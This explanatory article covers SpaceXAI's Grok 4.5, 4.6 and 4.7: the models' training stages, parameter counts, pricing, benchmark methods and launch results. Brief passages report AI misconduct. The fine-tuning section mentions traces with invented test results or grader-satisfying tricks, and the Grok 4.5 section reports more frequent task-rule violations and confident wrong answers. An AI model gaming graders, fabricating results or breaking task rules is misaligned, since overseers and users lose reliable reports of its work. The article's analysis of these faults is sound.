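# Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7: what xAI announced in July 2026 and what it released

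## Background: SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 and how such models are made and measured

Grok is a family of large language models, the kind of AI system that powers chatbots and coding assistants, made by Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. In July 2026 Musk announced two successors to Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI had released on July 8. Grok 4.6 would keep Grok 4.5's 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and improve the later stages of its training. Grok 4.7 would use a new model with 2.1 trillion parameters. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026) and Grok 4.7 on September 21.

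### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded the company as xAI in 2023. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, for $33 billion in stock, and on February 2, 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk justified the merger mainly by the prospect of data centers in orbit. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) pointed out that his announcement did not mention Grok.

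xAI was in some disorder when SpaceX bought it. In March, as co-founders were leaving, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported the remark along with the departure of Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation.

xAI became SpaceXAI in stages. On May 6 Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company and that "SpaceXAI" would stand for SpaceX's AI products, according to China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). SpaceX listed on the stock market in June. On July 6 xAI's account on X took the new name, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported, and Grok 4.5 came out two days later. SpaceXAI is a trading name of the old legal entity, XAI LLC, according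 to a footnote in the company's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which describes the model's training, abilities and safety tests.

In April, SpaceX announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor, whose AI code editor launched in 2023, for $60 billion or to pay it $10 billion for working together. SpaceX chose to buy in mid-June, the week after its stock market debut, as WTOP (2026) reported. The purchase took effect on August 14, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). The deal gave SpaceXAI, which had few business customers, a product that programmers already used. Cursor needed computing power, and in its statement on the closing it emphasized its new access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models).

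When Grok 4.5 came out, SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor but did not yet own it. Press reports from July are unreliable on this deal. Axios' *Scoop* described Grok 4.5 as SpaceXAI's first release since acquiring Cursor, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reported that the two companies had not yet decided between the purchase and the $10 billion. The purchase closed two days after Grok 4.6 came out, so Grok 4.7 was the first of the three models that SpaceX released as Cursor's owner.

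OpenAI responded to the purchase on August 28 by giving notice that it would wind down the contract under which Cursor offers OpenAI's models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. By contrast, Anthropic, the other main rival, agreed in May to pay SpaceX close to $45 billion for computing, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, and Google has a similar arrangement. Axios noted that as SpaceXAI's own models grow, it may have to choose between training them and renting out the machines.

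### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns a piece of text into a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. Training sets the model's parameters, which are the numbers in that arithmetic, and it proceeds in stages. Of the two models announced in July, Grok 4.6 would be made by redoing the later stages, while Grok 4.7 needed training from the first stage.

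Pretraining, the first and longest stage, produces the base model. The network processes trillions of tokens of text and at every position assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times. To predict code or chemistry papers well, a network has to learn a good deal about code and chemistry.

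Grok 4.5 was built on a base model called V9-Medium, or V9 for short. SpaceXAI lists the training data as public data, data generated inside the company and other data it had secured the rights to use, with a cutoff of January 2026. The training run used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), and the company put much effort into removing duplicates, scoring texts for quality and choosing the mix of subjects.

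The base model then goes through what SpaceXAI calls supplemental training, which is more training on selected data. The card also uses the term "targeted midtraining", the more common name in the field for a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Here the selected data were anonymized records of work in Cursor. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* puts the amount at trillions of tokens. Public code mostly shows finished programs, while Cursor's records also show the work that leads to them, including what developers ask for and how an AI agent uses its tools in response. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by opening files and running commands.)

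A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. The developer collects examples of good answers and good work, and trains the model to imitate them. The computation is the same as in pretraining, but the set of texts is far smaller and more carefully chosen.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks rather than by imitating examples. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. In a common version, the model tries the same task several times, and the program compares each score with the average. If three of eight attempts at fixing a bug pass the tests, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.375. Each success then counts as +0.625 and each failure as −0.375, and training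 adjusts the parameters accordingly. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

Developers therefore need a constant supply of hard problems. Cursor observes that a model stops learning from existing tasks once it improves, and many of the problems for Grok 4.5 had to be hard enough that even the best models failed at them. Writing such problems by hand is slow, so Cursor's engineers specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the environment in which the model would practice. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. SpaceXAI used hundreds of thousands of tasks, most of them multi-step software engineering, and graded the attempts partly with automatic checks and partly with other models. A single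 attempt could run for many hours, while training continued on attempts that had already finished.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training. A company can produce a new version within weeks by repeating post-training on a base model it already has, without paying for pretraining again.

### Size, price and effort

Grok 4.5, like most large models today, has two relevant parameter counts, total and active. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router picks a few experts, and the rest stay idle. The total count covers every parameter the company has to keep in memory, and the active count covers only those used to process one token. The computation needed to run the model depends mostly on the active count, at roughly two arithmetic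 operations per active parameter per token. For example, a hypothetical model with 1 trillion total parameters and 50 billion active ones needs about 100 billion operations per token, while a model of the same total size without experts would need about 2 trillion.

Neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor gave an active parameter count for Grok 4.5 at launch. Musk gave the total of 1.5 trillion and said the model was three times the size of the previous one. His comparison is some indication of how much the model can store, but little indication of how much more it costs to run. For the same reason, a 40% increase in total parameters, from 1.5 to 2.1 trillion, need not raise running costs by 40%.

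Customers pay by the token. Grok 4.5 costs $2 per million input tokens, the text that goes into the model, and $6 per million output tokens, the text it produces, including its reasoning. A request with 100,000 tokens of code and a 5,000-token reply therefore costs 23 cents. Two other rules affect the price of long jobs. Recently processed input that is still in the system's cache costs $0.50 per million tokens, and prices double for requests above 200,000 tokens. An agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, so cached input makes up much of its token use.

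These prices were low for a model of this class. Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's top model until shortly before then, cost $5 and $25, according to Axios. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of its new model, and $1 and $6 for Luna, the cheapest, according to Engadget. The cost of a task also depends on token efficiency, meaning how few tokens the model needs to finish it, so a model with half the price per token is more expensive to use if it needs three times as many tokens.

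Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before and while it answers. More effort usually improves results but uses more output tokens and takes longer. The labels run from high through xhigh to max, but each company defines its own, so the same label does not necessarily mean the same effort. In the model card, SpaceXAI mostly compares Grok 4.5 at high with Opus 4.8 at max and GPT-5.5 at xhigh, and these labels do not show how much the models' effort differed.

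### How testers score models

Many tests have a clear pass mark: the repaired program runs, or it doesn't. A business report or a slide deck has none. For such work testers show a judge two models' results for the same task and ask which is better, and from many such comparisons they calculate Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the usual scale the chance that model A beats model B is

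P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the difference counts. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work from many occupations, Grok 4.5 had a rating of 1543 at launch, against 1600 for Opus 4.8 and 1513 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. By the formula a judge would prefer Grok's work to that of Opus about 42% of the time, and to that of GLM about 54% of the time. A gap of 57 points sounds larger than it is.

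The firm that ran this test, Artificial Analysis, evaluates models independently of their makers and combines the results into the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the version in use in November 2026, which has nine tests in four equally weighted groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general). A gain of 10 points on a test with a weight of 15% raises the index by 1.5 points. The firm first converts Elo ratings to percentages. For its main test of knowledge work, it subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1500 counts as 50%.

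The July version used different tests. GDPval-AA, for instance, was part of the index when Grok 4.5 came out but no longer is. The firm replaces tests as models master them, which keeps the index useful for ranking current models but means that a July score can't be compared with a November one.

In coding tests, a model works through a harness, the software that gives it tools and runs it as an agent. SpaceXAI's harness is Grok Build, OpenAI's is Codex and Anthropic's is Claude Code. A good harness can raise a score noticeably, so Artificial Analysis scores a model and a harness as a pair in its Coding Agent Index.

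### Grok 4.5 at its release

On May 25 Musk announced that the V9 base model had finished training. He said that a lot of Cursor data had gone into it, with more to come, and that reinforcement learning would begin within days. Grok 4.5 reached users about six weeks later, which was later than he had forecast. Cursor said that the two companies had trained it jointly. Cursor's earlier model, Composer 2.5, specialized in coding. The companies used a broader mix of data for Grok 4.5, including research papers and scientific and office tasks as well as code.

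Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", only faster and cheaper. The tests Artificial Analysis published on launch day largely support him. *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports 54 points on the Intelligence Index, 16 more than Grok 4.3 had. *Model Drop* (2026), from the newsletter handyai, lists the three models ahead of it: Anthropic's Fable 5 with 60, Opus 4.8 with 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 55. The two-point gap to Opus 4.8 is small enough to justify "Opus-class". The fourth place is as of launch day, and OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to the general public the next day.

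Grok 4.5 scored 76 on the Coding Agent Index when run in Grok Build, level with GPT-5.5 in Codex and just below Fable 5 in Claude Code. The index combines three tests: DeepSWE, in which an agent resolves issues in real code repositories; Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-Atlas QnA, which asks questions about a codebase. SpaceXAI's card lists Grok 4.5's scores on these tests as 62.0%, 83.3% and 84.0%, which average about 76.

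The DeepSWE score is the least reliable of the three. The 62% comes from version 1.0, where each model ran in its own maker's harness. On version 1.1, the benchmark's creator, Datacurve, ran every model in one neutral harness. Grok 4.5 fell to 53%, while Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each rose by about three or four points. The test and the harness changed together, so the cause of the drop is uncertain, but this is the pattern we would expect if Grok 4.5 relies on its own harness. The higher score is more relevant to customers who use Grok 4.5 inside Grok Build, and the lower score to those who plan to run it in other software.

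Handyai also pointed to AutomationBench-AA, a simulated office test in which agents work across business software such as email and customer databases. Grok 4.5 scored 51.4%, compared with 48.6% for Fable 5. However, Grok 4.5 broke task rules more often than Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, with 0.63 violations per task compared with 0.55 for Opus.

Cursor left its own benchmark, CursorBench, out of the launch because an earlier snapshot of its codebase had been accidentally included in the training data. The company disclosed this in a footnote, wrote that the exact effect was unclear and removed the data for future models. Such contamination is a risk of the partnership. Cursor was valuable as a partner because it had data from real programming work, and the more of that data goes into training, the harder it becomes to keep a test built from Cursor's own work separate.

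Grok 4.5 stood out for its low cost. It used about 14,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, over 60% fewer than Opus 4.8, and the average task cost $0.31. At $6 per million, those output tokens cost about 8 cents, so most of the cost was for input. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 also used fewer output tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of repository issues, with 15,954 per task against 67,020 for Opus 4.8 at max effort. Opus solved 69.2% of the issues, and Grok 4.5 solved 64.7%.

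On the coding index, Artificial Analysis measured a cost per task of $2.49 for Grok 4.5 (in one place it gives $2.59), $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5. It attributes Grok's lower cost to both low prices and low token use, but its own figures suggest that token use alone explains the difference from GPT-5.5. Grok 4.5 used 1.9 million tokens per task and GPT-5.5 used 6.2 million, so Grok cost about $1.31 per million tokens and GPT-5.5 about $0.82, even though Grok's list price was more than 60% lower. This is probably because SpaceXAI charges a quarter of the normal input price for cached text, while competitors charge between 1% and 10%, according to handyai.

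Grok 4.5's least flattering result came from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. It answered 52% of the questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3, but its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%. The two percentages have different bases. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, while the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining.

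| Per 100 questions | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 35 | 52 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 26 |
| Declined | 49 | 22 |
| Share right among questions attempted | 68% | 67% |

Grok 4.5 attempted far more questions than Grok 4.3 and got about the same share of them right, two in three. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions missed or declined, which fell from 65 in a hundred to 48. That fall alone would have raised the rate from 25% to 34%, even with the same 16 wrong answers. The rest of the increase comes from ten additional wrong answers. Artificial Analysis describes this as a common pattern in larger models, which have more knowledge and are also more confident in it.

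Whether the trade is a good one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The firm's summary score for the test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Grok 4.5 scored 26, up from 18 for Grok 4.3. But Grok 4.3, which declines to answer more often, comes out ahead if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The harm is probably below that level for a programmer who runs the code and sees it fail, and above it for someone relying on an unchecked legal or medical fact.

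SpaceXAI's card gives a very different hallucination rate for Grok 4.5, 0.98%, which cannot be compared with the Artificial Analysis rate. SpaceXAI used its own test to measure how often the model made unsupported claims in a single reply to a request for information. Artificial Analysis asks hard questions and calculates its rate only from those the model did not answer correctly.

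## What Musk announced in July 2026

Musk announced the two models in short posts on X. On July 18 he described a new model with about 2 trillion parameters. On July 28 he gave names, sizes and rough dates for two models, Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7. The larger was almost certainly the model he had described on July 18.

### The post of July 18

Musk wrote the first post at 01:25 UTC on July 18, Friday evening in the United States. Basenor, a Tesla accessories shop that also runs a news desk, reported it in *xAI's 2T Model* (2026). Musk said a 2-trillion-parameter model would finish its initial training the following week. He said it would be better than the 1.5-trillion model "in every way", with speed and token efficiency "close to our 1.5T", and that it "might be able to exceed Kimi".

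"Initial training" most likely means pretraining, with more work to follow before release. As a rough guide, Grok 4.5 came out 44 days after Musk announced the end of V9's training. The same interval from the week of July 20 would put the release between September 2 and 8. Musk did not name a month. Basenor mentioned August, based on what it called background reporting.

About an hour after the first post, Musk confirmed the name Grok 4.6 in a very brief reply to X user Andrew Curran. Basenor's *Grok 4.6 Confirmed* (2026) noted that Musk gave no date or features. He also didn't give the model's size, which several news sites later misreported.

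### Why Kimi was the model to beat

Kimi is the model family of Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that had launched Kimi K3 on July 16. K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), three points more than Grok 4.5 and one more than Opus 4.8. By July 17, six models scored higher than Grok 4.5, up from three when it launched, because OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6.

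The gap was wider in office work, where K3 had an Elo rating of 1668 on GDPval-AA v2 and Grok 4.5 had 1543. By the Elo formula, a judge would prefer K3's work about 67% of the time. Grok 4.5 still cost much less, at $0.31 per index task against K3's $0.94.

Beating Kimi K3 would have put Grok in third place, behind Fable 5 with 60 points and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Moonshot conceded on its Kimi blog that K3 trailed both. The goal was modest by Musk's standards, and he hedged it.

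Musk was suggesting that a smaller model might overtake K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% more than the 2 trillion he was describing. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

Moonshot published K3's weights (its parameter files) on July 27, the deadline it had set. Developers can download, fine-tune and deploy the model, according to Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026) had reported that morning that they would also be able to modify it and host it on their own machines. Anyone can therefore check K3's size, whereas outsiders have had to rely on Musk's figure for the size of Grok 4.5.

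### The post of July 28

The second post went up at 15:20 UTC on July 28, 2026. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID, and dividing the ID by 2²² gives the number of milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. For the post linked in Mullick (2026), *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*, the result is two seconds past 15:20. The timing of Chinese press reports confirms this. A one-line news flash, 东方财富网's *马斯克表示 Grok 4.6预计在8月7日发布* (2026), appeared at 23:21 Beijing time, one minute after the post. Eight minutes later, 第一财经's *马斯克：Grok 4.6预计在8月7日发布* (2026) reported the size of Grok 4.7.

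Musk said Grok 4.6 "releases around August 7" and described it as "the 1.5T model with significantly improved SFT & RL" (supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). He said Grok 4.7 "will be the 2.1T model released a few weeks later". He called it "better than 4.6 in every way, except slightly slower to serve" (to run for users), "albeit with even better token efficiency".

Musk did not say that Grok 4.7 was the 2-trillion-parameter model he mentioned on July 18, but the details fit. He used the phrase "in every way" again, and a model that finished pretraining in late July could plausibly come out some weeks after August 7. Rounding 2.1 trillion to 2 trillion is also normal in the industry. Moonshot, for example, describes its 2.8-trillion-parameter model as "3T-class".

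If both posts were about the same model, Musk changed his forecast in ten days. He first expected about the same speed and token efficiency as the 1.5-trillion model, then slightly lower speed and better token efficiency. He also changed the model it had to beat from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, which was itself meant to be an improvement, and he no longer mentioned Kimi.

Grok 4.6 would be the same size as Grok 4.5, so any improvement would have to come from training. An improvement from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 would be harder to explain, because Grok 4.7's new base model was larger and had also been trained differently.

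### Reports that got the sizes wrong

The post of July 28 confirmed that Grok 4.6 was the 1.5-trillion-parameter model, but some reports gave it two trillion. An early one was *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on July 18. The two-trillion figure was reasonable at the time, because Musk had described a 2-trillion model and then confirmed the name Grok 4.6 within the hour. He may have intended that name for the larger model and changed the numbering afterwards.

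The news aggregator Daily News repeated the mistake in *Elon Musk Announces Upcoming Release of 2T Parameter Grok 4.6 Model*, combining the 2-trillion figure with the August 7 release date. It also gave August 21 as the date for Grok 4.7, though Musk wrote only "a few weeks later".

tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7* had the right number but made the wrong comparison. It called 1.5 trillion parameters "a substantial step up from Grok 4.5" and told readers that the base model was bigger. Grok 4.5 already had 1.5 trillion. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the company describes the new model as building on Grok 4.5, with a longer run of supplemental training before the SFT and RL that Musk had mentioned. A reader who believed tbreak would have credited Grok 4.6's gains to size, when they came from training.

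tbreak also expanded Musk's "RL" to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That is a particular method, in which people's preferences between answers determine the scores. Musk did not specify it, and for Grok 4.5 SpaceXAI had described grading by automatic checks and by other models.

In July, Musk claimed only that his company's next model would beat its earlier ones and might beat Kimi. After Grok 4.6 was out, he made a bolder claim in response to a post by the AI startup Cognition, saying that Grok 4.7 would surpass every other model. IT之家's *马斯克预告Grok 4.7* (2026) has this later claim in its headline, and The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* repeats it next to the July claims.

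### What 600 billion more parameters change

Increasing the parameter count by 40%, from 1.5 trillion to 2.1 trillion, most clearly affects memory. If each parameter takes one byte (8 bits), the weights take up 1.5 terabytes at the smaller size and 2.1 terabytes at the larger. On chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, the weights alone would need six chips at the smaller size and eight at the larger.

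Developers can shrink these figures by storing each parameter less precisely. Kimi K3's weights are a 1.56-terabyte download, according to TechNews 科技新報's *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). That is about 4.5 bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 takes up only slightly more space than a 1.5-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, and a 2.1-trillion-parameter model at K3's precision would need about 1.2 terabytes. Musk did not mention precision.

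The effect on speed is much less certain, because speed depends mostly on the active count. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 256 experts, up from 192 in its predecessor, A.X K1. The total rose to 688 billion parameters, but the active count stayed at 33 billion, so both models need about 66 billion operations per token.

Musk's "2.1T" for Grok fits two designs that need different amounts of computation per token. Suppose the 1.5-trillion-parameter model has 100 billion active parameters (an invented figure). SpaceXAI could reach 2.1 trillion by adding experts while the router still picks the same number for each token, which would keep the work at about 200 billion operations per token. Or it could make every part of the network 40% larger, which would raise the active count to 140 billion and the work to about 280 billion operations per token.

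Extra experts can slow a model down even if the active count stays the same. A server handles tokens from many users at once, and different tokens go to different experts. In a model with K3's proportions, one token uses 16 of 896 experts, or 1.8%. If the router's choices were random and independent, the share of experts in use for a batch of *n* tokens would be

1 − (1 − 16/896)ⁿ,

which is 44% for 32 tokens and 99% for 256. At that point the chips have to read nearly the whole model from memory at every step, and a model with more experts takes longer to read. "Slightly slower to serve" is what we would expect from a model with more experts and the same active count. A small increase in the active count would explain it just as well.

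### Slower tokens, but fewer of them

Musk's two exceptions pull in opposite directions. A slower model takes longer over each token, while a more token-efficient one needs fewer tokens, and the time a model spends writing is the product of the two:

time = number of tokens × time per token.

If Grok 4.7 takes 20% longer per token than Grok 4.6, it must use at least 17% fewer tokens to finish a task sooner, because 1/1.2 is about 83%. If the time per token increased by 40%, in proportion to the model's size, it would need to use about 29% fewer.

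Grok 4.5 used about 14,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index. At an assumed 80 tokens per second, that takes 175 seconds. A model that needs 20% more time per token would take 210 seconds to produce the same output, so it would have to use fewer than about 11,700 tokens to finish sooner than Grok 4.5.

Speed is usually quoted in tokens per second, which makes mistakes easy here. A model that produces 20% fewer tokens per second takes 25% longer per token, so it has to use 20% fewer tokens to finish in the same time.

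Customers would save less money than time. An average index task cost 31 cents with Grok 4.5, and output accounted for only about 8 of those cents, so a 17% cut in output tokens would save little more than one cent at the same prices. The saving would be larger if the model also took fewer steps, because that would cut the input too.

### Which claims could be tested

| Post | Claim | How to check it |
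|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The 2T model finishes initial training the next week | A dated statement from the company |
| July 18 | It might exceed Kimi | Scores of both models on the same version of a test |
| July 28 | Grok 4.6 comes out around August 7 | The release date |
| July 28 | Grok 4.6 has 1.5T parameters and much better SFT and RL | The company's account of the training; scores against Grok 4.5 |
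| July 28 | Grok 4.7 has 2.1T parameters and follows a few weeks later | The company's stated size; the release date |
| July 28 | Grok 4.7 is better than Grok 4.6 in every way | The same tests at the same reasoning effort |
| July 28 | It is slightly slower to serve | Tokens per second |
| July 28 | It has even better token efficiency | Tokens per task on the same tests |

Musk's date for Grok 4.6 was the easiest claim to check, and it was five days too early. A single test on which Grok 4.7 does worse would refute "better in every way" if we take it literally, but scores vary a little from run to run, so a clear loss on an important test would be a fairer objection. "Slightly slower" and "a few weeks" have no agreed limit. "Might be able to exceed Kimi" cannot be wrong, although we can still ask whether the model exceeded Kimi.

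A model can use fewer tokens just by stopping early on hard problems, so a fair test of token efficiency has to compare scores as well as token counts at the same effort setting.

Most of what Musk wrote about the larger model was a forecast. On July 18 it had not finished its initial training. If training had run to schedule, by July 28 the model could hardly have been far into post-training, which has a large effect on how many tokens a model uses for a task. Musk could have had test results for Grok 4.6, which was due within ten days, but he published none for either model. Mullick noted the lack of independently verified benchmarks the same day.

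Musk also did not disclose Grok 4.7's prices, its active parameter count, the number of tokens it was trained on, or how much computation the training took. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per active parameter for each training token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Without those two figures for Grok 4.7, the 40% increase in total size does not show how much more training the new model received.

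## Grok 4.6: the same size with more training

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, 35 days after Grok 4.5 and five days later than Musk had forecast. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places it in the company's "1.5T-scale model family", as Musk had said, and lists a pretraining data cutoff of January 2026, the same as Grok 4.5's. The company does not name the base model. It was almost certainly V9 again, given that the two models share a size and cutoff and were released only five weeks apart, so they differ because of what SpaceXAI did after pretraining.

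### A longer supplemental run

In his July post, Musk promised better SFT and RL. SpaceXAI also ran the supplemental training that comes before them for longer than it had for Grok 4.5, though it did not say how much longer. This stage used data generated as late as June 2026, five months after the pretraining cutoff, and again included anonymized records of work in Cursor.

SpaceXAI added high-quality engineering data and model-generated texts on reasoning and advanced technical concepts. Such texts can supply what published ones leave out. For example, if a research paper skips the steps between two equations, a model can write them out several times, and a curator can discard the incorrect versions. SpaceXAI did not describe its own procedure in this detail.

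The company also improved its optimizer, the rule that turns the penalty on a batch of text into changes to the parameters. The simplest rule is

new value = old value − η × g,

where g is the slope of the penalty (how fast it rises as the parameter increases) and η sets the size of the step. The slope varies from batch to batch. If four batches give slopes of 3, −2, 3 and −2, this rule moves the parameter back and forth to cover a net distance of 2η. Most modern optimizers follow a running average of the slopes, which here is about 0.5, and cover the same distance in small steady steps. A good optimizer therefore reaches a lower penalty with the same data. SpaceXAI did not identify its optimizer or measure what it contributed, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from that of the extra data.

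### Examples written by Grok 4.5

For supervised fine-tuning, SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 write the examples that Grok 4.6 was trained to imitate. Each example is a trajectory, the full record of an attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The company says it used Grok 4.5 to "regenerate" the trajectories, which suggests it kept its existing tasks and replaced the old solutions.

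A model that imitates its predecessor can surpass it, mainly because it imitates only a selection of the predecessor's work. Suppose Grok 4.5 solves a certain kind of task in 30% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. If the developer keeps only the successes, the new model learns from mostly correct solutions, even though Grok 4.5 usually fails at the task. Checking whether a program works is also easier than writing it, so the checker doesn't have to be better at programming than Grok 4.5.

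Grok 4.6 also had a better starting point. Fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to work, such as when to open a file or run a test, and relies on knowledge from earlier stages. The longer supplemental run should have given Grok 4.6 more of that knowledge, so the same way of working could produce better results. Reinforcement learning came after fine-tuning and did not limit the model to Grok 4.5's solutions.

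Examples from a close relative probably also disturb the model less. The penalty is 0.69 for a token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 for one with a probability of 0.05. Solutions by a human expert or an unrelated model contain more of such unlikely tokens, which cause larger parameter changes that can damage abilities the model already has.

A model that learns by imitation picks up faults along with skills. A trace can end in the right answer and still contain an invented test result, or a trick that satisfied the grader without solving the problem. SpaceXAI therefore used models to check the traces and remove those it calls "problematic". It did not define the term or say how many traces it removed.

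As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 trajectories are faulty, and the filter catches 80% of those but also rejects 5% of the good ones. That leaves 200 faulty trajectories and 8,550 good ones, so the faulty share falls from 10% to 2.3%. If the checking model is related to Grok 4.5, it may well miss the kinds of errors Grok 4.5 tends to make, and Grok 4.6 would then learn those errors from the faulty trajectories that remain. Filtering also can't help with tasks that Grok 4.5 never solves, because they yield no good trajectories to keep.

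Grok 4.5 wrote the examples in several harnesses and at several reasoning efforts. The variety of harnesses addressed a weakness in Grok 4.5, which had scored lower on version 1.1 of DeepSWE, which uses a neutral harness. Grok 4.6 scored 65.9% on that version, 12 points more than Grok 4.5. The new examples may have helped, but a more capable model would have scored higher in any harness.

### Practice on specialist tasks

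In the last stage, SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 by reinforcement learning on office work, general coding and some specialties, including kernel optimization, web development and computer-aided design (CAD). A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, and optimizing it means making it produce the same result faster. Kernels suit reinforcement learning because a program can time them and compare their output with a reference. Software can also measure a machine part the model designed, but the look of a web page is much harder to score automatically.

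People did some of the scoring. SpaceXAI says that it used "human and synthetic reward signals", and it lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among its safety training methods. In July, tbreak had guessed that Musk's "RL" meant reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was partly right.

Grok 4.6 improved in these specialties. On SpaceXAI's internal kernel test it scored 37.2%, up from 29.7%, though Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's newest large model, scored 48.1%. On CADGenBench, where a model builds a 3D object from a design prompt, it rose from 33.2% to 40.9%, ahead of Opus 5 at 36.6%. The CAD result is better evidence because an outside company, Mecado, ran that test, while SpaceXAI wrote the kernel test itself and trained the model on very similar tasks.

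SpaceXAI also tested an earlier checkpoint of Grok 4.6 by having it optimize the software that runs Grok's chat service. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible optimizations, discarded those that didn't measurably improve the whole system, and submitted seven changes. Engineers put three of them into production, and together those three made the service read prompts 3.1% faster and write answers 1.5% faster.

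### The launch results

On launch day Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 at 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62). That was five points above Grok 4.5, which stood at 56 by August. Using Grok 4.5's July score of 54 would overstate the gain, because its rivals' scores had also risen by two or three points by then. Grok 4.6 scores 31 on a later version of the index.

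The table shows the index and nine other tests, with the organization that ran each one. Grok 4.6 ran at high effort, and its rivals nearly always ran at max. Most scores come from the August 17 revision of SpaceXAI's model card. Kimi K3's index score comes from 第一财经's *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026).

| Test (run by) | What it covers | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
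|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | Nine benchmarks combined | 56 | 61 | 63 | 62 | 61 | 60 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Artificial Analysis) | Office work from many occupations, Elo | 1526 | 1753 | 1849 | 1741 | 1728 | 1682 |
| AA-Briefcase (Artificial Analysis) | Office projects that span weeks, Elo | 1313 | 1577 | 1715 | 1574 | 1502 | 1541 |
| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | Banking, consulting and legal tasks | 47.1% | 57.5% | 60.6% | 59.2% | 56.7% | 55.4% |
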